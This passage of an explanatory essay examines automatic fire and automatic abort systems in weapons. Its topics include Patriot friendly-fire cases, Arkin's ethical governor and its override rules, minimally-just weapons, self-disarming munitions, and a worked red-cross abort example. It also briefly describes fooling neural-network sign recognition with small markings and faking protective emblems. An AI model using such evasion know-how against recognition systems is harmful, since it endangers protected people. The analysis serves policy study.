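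The remedies are harder to agree on. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley supports effective human control but doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, however well the Army trains them. The Tornado's destruction partly supports his doubt, since the Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired at the wrong target. More control would have helped only if the crew had also had better information and a reason to question the computer.

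People also often misidentify targets when they have more direct control. In a third incident in 2003, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the incident from the Navy's investigation. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that the ship narrowly missed a second jet and that nobody died.

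Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, and all six crew members survived. But EurAsian Times later relayed a report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had probably shot them down. If so, the incident is better evidence about human pilots than about automatic fire.

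A fair test of automatic fire would compare its mistakes with those of human crews facing the same targets in the same airspace. The shootdowns can't provide that comparison, because nobody knows how many friendly aircraft or missiles a fully manual Patriot force would have hit. They do show that such a system can't be judged only by its success against real missiles, since the Patriot stopped almost everything it was supposed to stop but had an unacceptable record against friendly aircraft.

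Those mistakes also weakened the Army's missile defences. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the restriction effectively removed the batteries from the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire at them. An F-16 pilot who switches off Auto-GCAS after a false fly-up similarly loses protection, and C_false should include this loss in both cases.

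### Selecting automatic mode in advance

The Patriot's record is evidence about automatic fire, but not directly about a machine taking over the decision to fire, because people normally select the automatic mode before an attack. The F/A-18 case is less clear because the officer may not have known or remembered which mode the batteries were in, although someone had selected that mode earlier.

A person who selects the mode in advance can judge the surroundings as well as the target. A commander can check whether an attack is likely, warn friendly aircraft and confirm that no airliner is due. The commander should turn on automatic fire only in the conditions described by the table's top row, where real dangers are common and few activations are false. That judgement can be wrong, as it was over Iraq, where the missile threat was real but friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the missiles.

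A machine-initiated takeover would matter mostly in situations that commanders had not anticipated, because if they had expected an attack too fast for the crew, they could already have selected automatic mode. The remaining cases are surprise attacks on a weapon that people had left under manual control, often because they thought the danger was low or there was a lot of friendly traffic. The machine would then be operating near the bottom row, where most activations are false, and nobody would have cleared the airspace. Auto-GCAS does not have this problem, because the ground is just as dangerous whether or not the pilot expects it.

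The unconscious gun crew is still an exception. Its ship is already under attack, so another missile is likely. A commander could authorise the gun in advance to fire automatically if the crew stops responding, and could limit that authorisation to one area, a few minutes, and objects moving too fast to be crewed aircraft. This would keep much of the benefit of a takeover, and a person would still have judged the surroundings beforehand.

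For surprise attacks without such an authorisation, the machine could take over a less dangerous task than firing the gun, such as sounding an alarm, turning the ship or launching decoys. Each of these has a much lower C_false than firing at an unidentified aircraft, so weaker evidence could justify it and the machine could act much earlier.

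## Automatic takeovers that stop a weapon from firing

A machine could also take over a weapon solely to stop it, by blocking a shot, steering a missile away or ending an attack. A mistaken takeover would waste a shot rather than fire one, so C_false, the harm from acting when there is no real danger, is usually much lower than for automatic fire. A 1907 treaty called for simple versions, and researchers have since proposed weapons that would recognise a hospital or a surrendering soldier.

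### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with funding from the US Army. He took the name from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and checks every proposed lethal action.

It works from two lists of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the orders for a particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The robot may fire only if all of these conditions hold:

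- It has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No prohibition applies.
- At least one obligation applies.
- The expected harm to civilians is not too great for the target's military importance.

If any condition fails, the governor blocks the shot and tells the operator why, and the robot continues its mission.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, enemy fighters gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, much as Taliban fighters had in 2006 when the American military declined to bomb them. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched possible weapons and release points, then chose a 500-pound bomb and an aim point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

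The convoy scenario shows that the governor weighs bystanders' lives against the value of a target, as well as withholding fire. The prototype used a table of five levels of military importance, the highest of which allowed heavy civilian harm. Arkin's team described the values as hypothetical, but someone would have to choose real ones before an army could use the system. The simulations also assumed accurate target recognition.

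In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe two ways to overrule the governor. One operator can stop a permitted shot immediately from the console. Releasing a forbidden shot takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule the shot would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the second override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

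An F-16 pilot can cancel a fly-up without anyone's permission. The governor's rule is stricter, which makes sense because an operator who wrongly releases a shot mainly endangers other people.

The governor remained a prototype, as far as is publicly known. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use his. He told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version for health care.

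### Minimally-just weapons

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that Arkin's governor is meant to do too much, because a machine that reasons about everything the law permits, including how much civilian harm is proportionate, can go wrong in many ways. They propose a "minimally-just" weapon with a short, fixed list of what it must not hit: protected symbols and places, people signalling surrender, and people who can no longer fight. Humans would still choose every target through the normal military process.

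The weapon would abort an ordered strike if it detected something on the list that the planners had not expected, and it would log the event for review. Galliott and Scholz describe no way to override an abort in flight. However, if planners already know about a sign, such as a red cross that the enemy has painted on an ammunition store, they can allow for it before launch, when there is time to check the facts.

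Nobody appears to have fielded such a weapon. Galliott and Scholz say existing technology could make one possible, and object that a ban on artificial intelligence in weapons might prevent it. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. But passenger trains carry no protected symbol, so the short list would not have saved this one. Adding civilian vehicles would make the list more useful, but would also bring the weapon much closer to the general reasoning they want to avoid.

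The design resembles run time assurance, with the human order as the main controller and the abort as the backup. But its monitor would be much harder to check than the F-16's, because the weapon would probably rely on a neural network to recognize a red cross. Issues in Science and Technology's *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (2018) mentions a related proposal for fast-acting "AI Guardians" to oversee weapons, which would be hard to check for the same reason.

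### Munitions that disarm themselves

The stopping mechanisms already in service are much simpler. A self-destructing munition blows itself up, a self-neutralising one makes itself unable to explode, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a part such as its battery runs out. The trigger is usually elapsed time or distance, and people usually cannot override the mechanism after launch.

The United States paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), written for the talks on autonomous weapons, gives several examples of munitions that destroy or disable themselves. Anti-aircraft guns often fire rounds that destroy themselves after a miss, so that they do less damage when they come down. Army engineers have worked on a .50-calibre bullet that breaks apart after a certain distance. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines called for mines and torpedoes that become harmless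 once they have served their purpose.

A later protocol on land mines allows no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. If one in ten fails to self-destruct, the backup mechanism can fail in at most one in 100 of those mines. The United States' paper gives no failure rates from actual use, so it shows that these mechanisms exist but not how well they work.

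A timer also can't distinguish one victim from another. A mine that disarms itself after 30 days protects a farmer who returns in the second month, but not one who returns on the second day.

These mechanisms can also help a state keep a weapon that others have banned. Galliott and Scholz note that the United States never ratified the treaty against anti-personnel mines and instead turned to mines that self-destruct or deactivate. The United States similarly urges states to encourage humanitarian innovation in autonomous weapons instead of trying to ban them. Mines with these mechanisms may well do less harm than older ones, but a successful ban would reduce harm further.

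### The American rule on ending an attack

Directive 3000.09 applies a time limit to the whole attack. In the 2012 wording that the United States quoted in August 2018, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within a time that fits the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must either end the attack or request more input from the operator, who can then authorise it to continue.

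American weapons are required to be designed to end an attack or request input when a time limit expires, though the requirement is no evidence that a particular weapon meets it. The limit is also only a rough guide to whether the commander still wants the attack. If a weapon has a 30-minute limit and the two sides agree to a ceasefire two minutes after launch, the limit alone will not stop the attack. A shorter limit would catch more such changes but also end more attacks that the commander still wants. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can't request input, so the rule requires it to end the attack.

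### A red cross seconds before impact

Suppose a crew has chosen an armoured vehicle as a target and fired a missile at it. As the missile approaches at 250 metres a second, its camera picks up what may be a red cross on the vehicle's side.

If the missile can turn at 5 g and has to miss by 150 metres, it needs about √(2 × 150 / 49) ≈ 2.5 seconds, so it has to start turning at least 620 metres away. At that distance, a cross one metre wide covers only about six pixels on a camera with 640 pixels across a 10-degree view. Five seconds before impact, it covers about three. Waiting would give the software a clearer image, but the missile would then be too close to steer clear. The software could still disarm the warhead, but the missile's body would hit the vehicle.

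The three Auto-GCAS rules can be adapted to this missile:

1. Do no harm: The abort must not kill someone whom the ordered strike would have spared. The missile needs a safe place to fall, such as an empty field chosen before launch. If there isn't one, disarming the warhead may be safer than turning.
2. Do not interfere: The missile must not abandon lawful attacks. A nuisance would be an abort that the commander judges to be wrong after seeing the recording, perhaps because the cross was a fake or a patch of rust.
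3. Prevent wrongful strikes: The missile must not hit people or things that the sign protects.

If the vehicle is really a rocket launcher that goes on to kill soldiers, the abort has contributed to their deaths. It seems better to count those deaths under interference than under "do no harm", because the Auto-GCAS rule covers crashes that the system itself causes. Almost any target might later kill someone, so if such deaths counted under "do no harm", almost any abort could break that rule. The deaths still matter in setting the limit on nuisances.

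The F-16's ranking would put protecting the people in the ambulance last. That order suits a system that protects the person it interrupts, but here the interruptions would hinder the commander, while a missed sign would endanger the patients. The law also conflicts with that order when the sign is clear, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. The rule against interference can therefore come first only when the sign is doubtful.

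The detector could stop more lawful strikes than mistaken ones. Suppose one strike in 1,000 is heading for a marked medical target by mistake, and the detector catches 95 percent of these but mistakes 1 percent of lawful targets for medical ones. In 10,000 strikes, it would stop nine or ten of the ten mistaken strikes and about 100 lawful ones. If each mistaken strike would have killed 40 people and stopping a lawful strike leads to two deaths on average, the aborts would prevent about 380 deaths and lead to about 200. If stopping a lawful strike leads to five deaths, the aborts would lead to about 500 and do more harm than good.

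Even in the favourable case, a commander would see about ten wrong aborts for every right one, and would be strongly tempted to switch the detector off, for much the same reason that pilots switched off their ground warnings. Hobbs and Li recommend letting users adjust the tolerance for risk, because what counts as a nuisance differs between missions. On the missile, however, a commander could use such a setting to reduce protection for patients who have no say in it.

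The F-16's limit of 1.5 seconds came from pilots' own recoveries. Patients can't take part in an equivalent test, so someone else has to represent them. Galliott and Scholz suggest that states' legal reviews of new weapons include the ability to detect protected objects as a recommended standard, which they think might interest the International Committee of the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for states to develop common good practices on testing, legal review and after-action review. Armed forces could reasonably measure the nuisance rate, while an agreed outside standard sets the lowest acceptable detection rate.

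### Lives lost by holding fire

When a system blocks a shot, people whom the shot would have saved may die. The fighters at the cemetery could attack someone the next day. The usual reply is that the law already accepts this risk when it protects hospitals and prisoners, and that the force whose shot was blocked can often strike the target later. The second point is weak when the target is a launcher about to fire, because it may fire before a later strike.

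Asking a person to confirm the abort reduces mistakes but takes time. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues point out in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024) that even a pause gives the other side a chance to defend itself or destroy the weapon. Confirmation works best for a drone that can circle at a safe distance. The missile in the example cannot do this, so its software would have to act alone.

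### Fake signs

An enemy who learns that a weapon won't strike a red cross has a reason to paint the sign on military targets. Using the sign this way is a war crime if it leads to death or serious injury, but some fighters will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that planners can check suspicious signs with the Red Cross, and that the weapon ignores any sign the planners already know about. This would limit repeated use of the same fake, but the first use would still stop the weapon.

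A faker could also target the software directly. Galliott and Scholz cite an experiment in which small markings made a neural network read every altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. A second team found that the same markings did not fool a system that first located the sign in the scene, but an enemy could design new markings for that system.

Hinck and colleagues propose an electronic emblem that would be harder to fake. A hospital would transmit a coded radar signal, and an approaching weapon would check the code and position against a database. The weapon would then exchange a short-range radio signal with a tag at the site and abort if everything matched. A digital certificate, like those browsers use to verify websites, would authenticate the emblem, and a central authority could revoke the certificate after misuse. The radar signal could arrive up to 30 seconds before impact, which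 in some cases would be enough time to evacuate a building.

The scheme is still a proposal, and Hinck and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. An enemy could jam the signal and leave a real hospital exposed. States would have to refit or retire older weapons. A successful fake signal would also be more valuable than a fake painted marking, because it could automatically halt an attack.

### Less careful operators

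People who choose targets may check them less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of its own proposal. The danger depends on what share of the mistakes the weapon can catch. If it caught 95 percent, planners would have to make 20 times as many mistakes before the harm returned to its old level. But most civilians carry no protected sign, so a weapon that relies on such signs might catch far fewer. If it caught only 10 percent, a rise of about 11 percent in mistakes would cancel the benefit.

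Good records are a partial answer. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that an audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold a commander to account, but does not absolve the commander. A log of aborted strikes would be especially useful because each correct abort would point to a planner's mistake, but the weapon would have to be able to send the data back. Hinck and colleagues warn that a drone's operators might never learn that it had avoided a target.

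Forms and checkboxes may help less, because operators who click through the same screens before every mission could easily stop reading them. Arkin and colleagues built an adviser that makes operators accept each mission obligation in turn. A tester posing as a new user confirmed that it displayed the right rules, but the team had not yet shown that it improved operators' decisions.

### Recognising people and places

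Protected people are much harder to recognise than terrain, partly because a soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person by dropping a rifle. Arkin concedes that humans struggle to identify legitimate targets in the confusion of battle, though he expects future robots to do better. Even marked vehicles are hard to identify. Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in small painted emblems.

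To recognize wounded and surrendering soldiers, they suggest training a neural network to read posture and body temperature. They acknowledge that fighters could learn which posture the software treats as harmless and imitate it. They also consider fitting every handheld weapon with a radio tag and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A fighter could defeat that system by removing the tag.

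Fixed sites are the most promising case, because software can compare coordinates without interpreting a picture. The United States describes CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles, as already having programmable no-fire zones. These zones are fairly similar to the F-16's terrain map, since both specify in advance which places a machine should avoid, and both depend on accurate data.

Hinck and colleagues cite the mistaken American air strike that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The organisation had given the military the hospital's coordinates. An aircraft that blocked its own weapons from firing at listed sites could have prevented the attack, if someone had loaded the list and the crew had not switched the block off.
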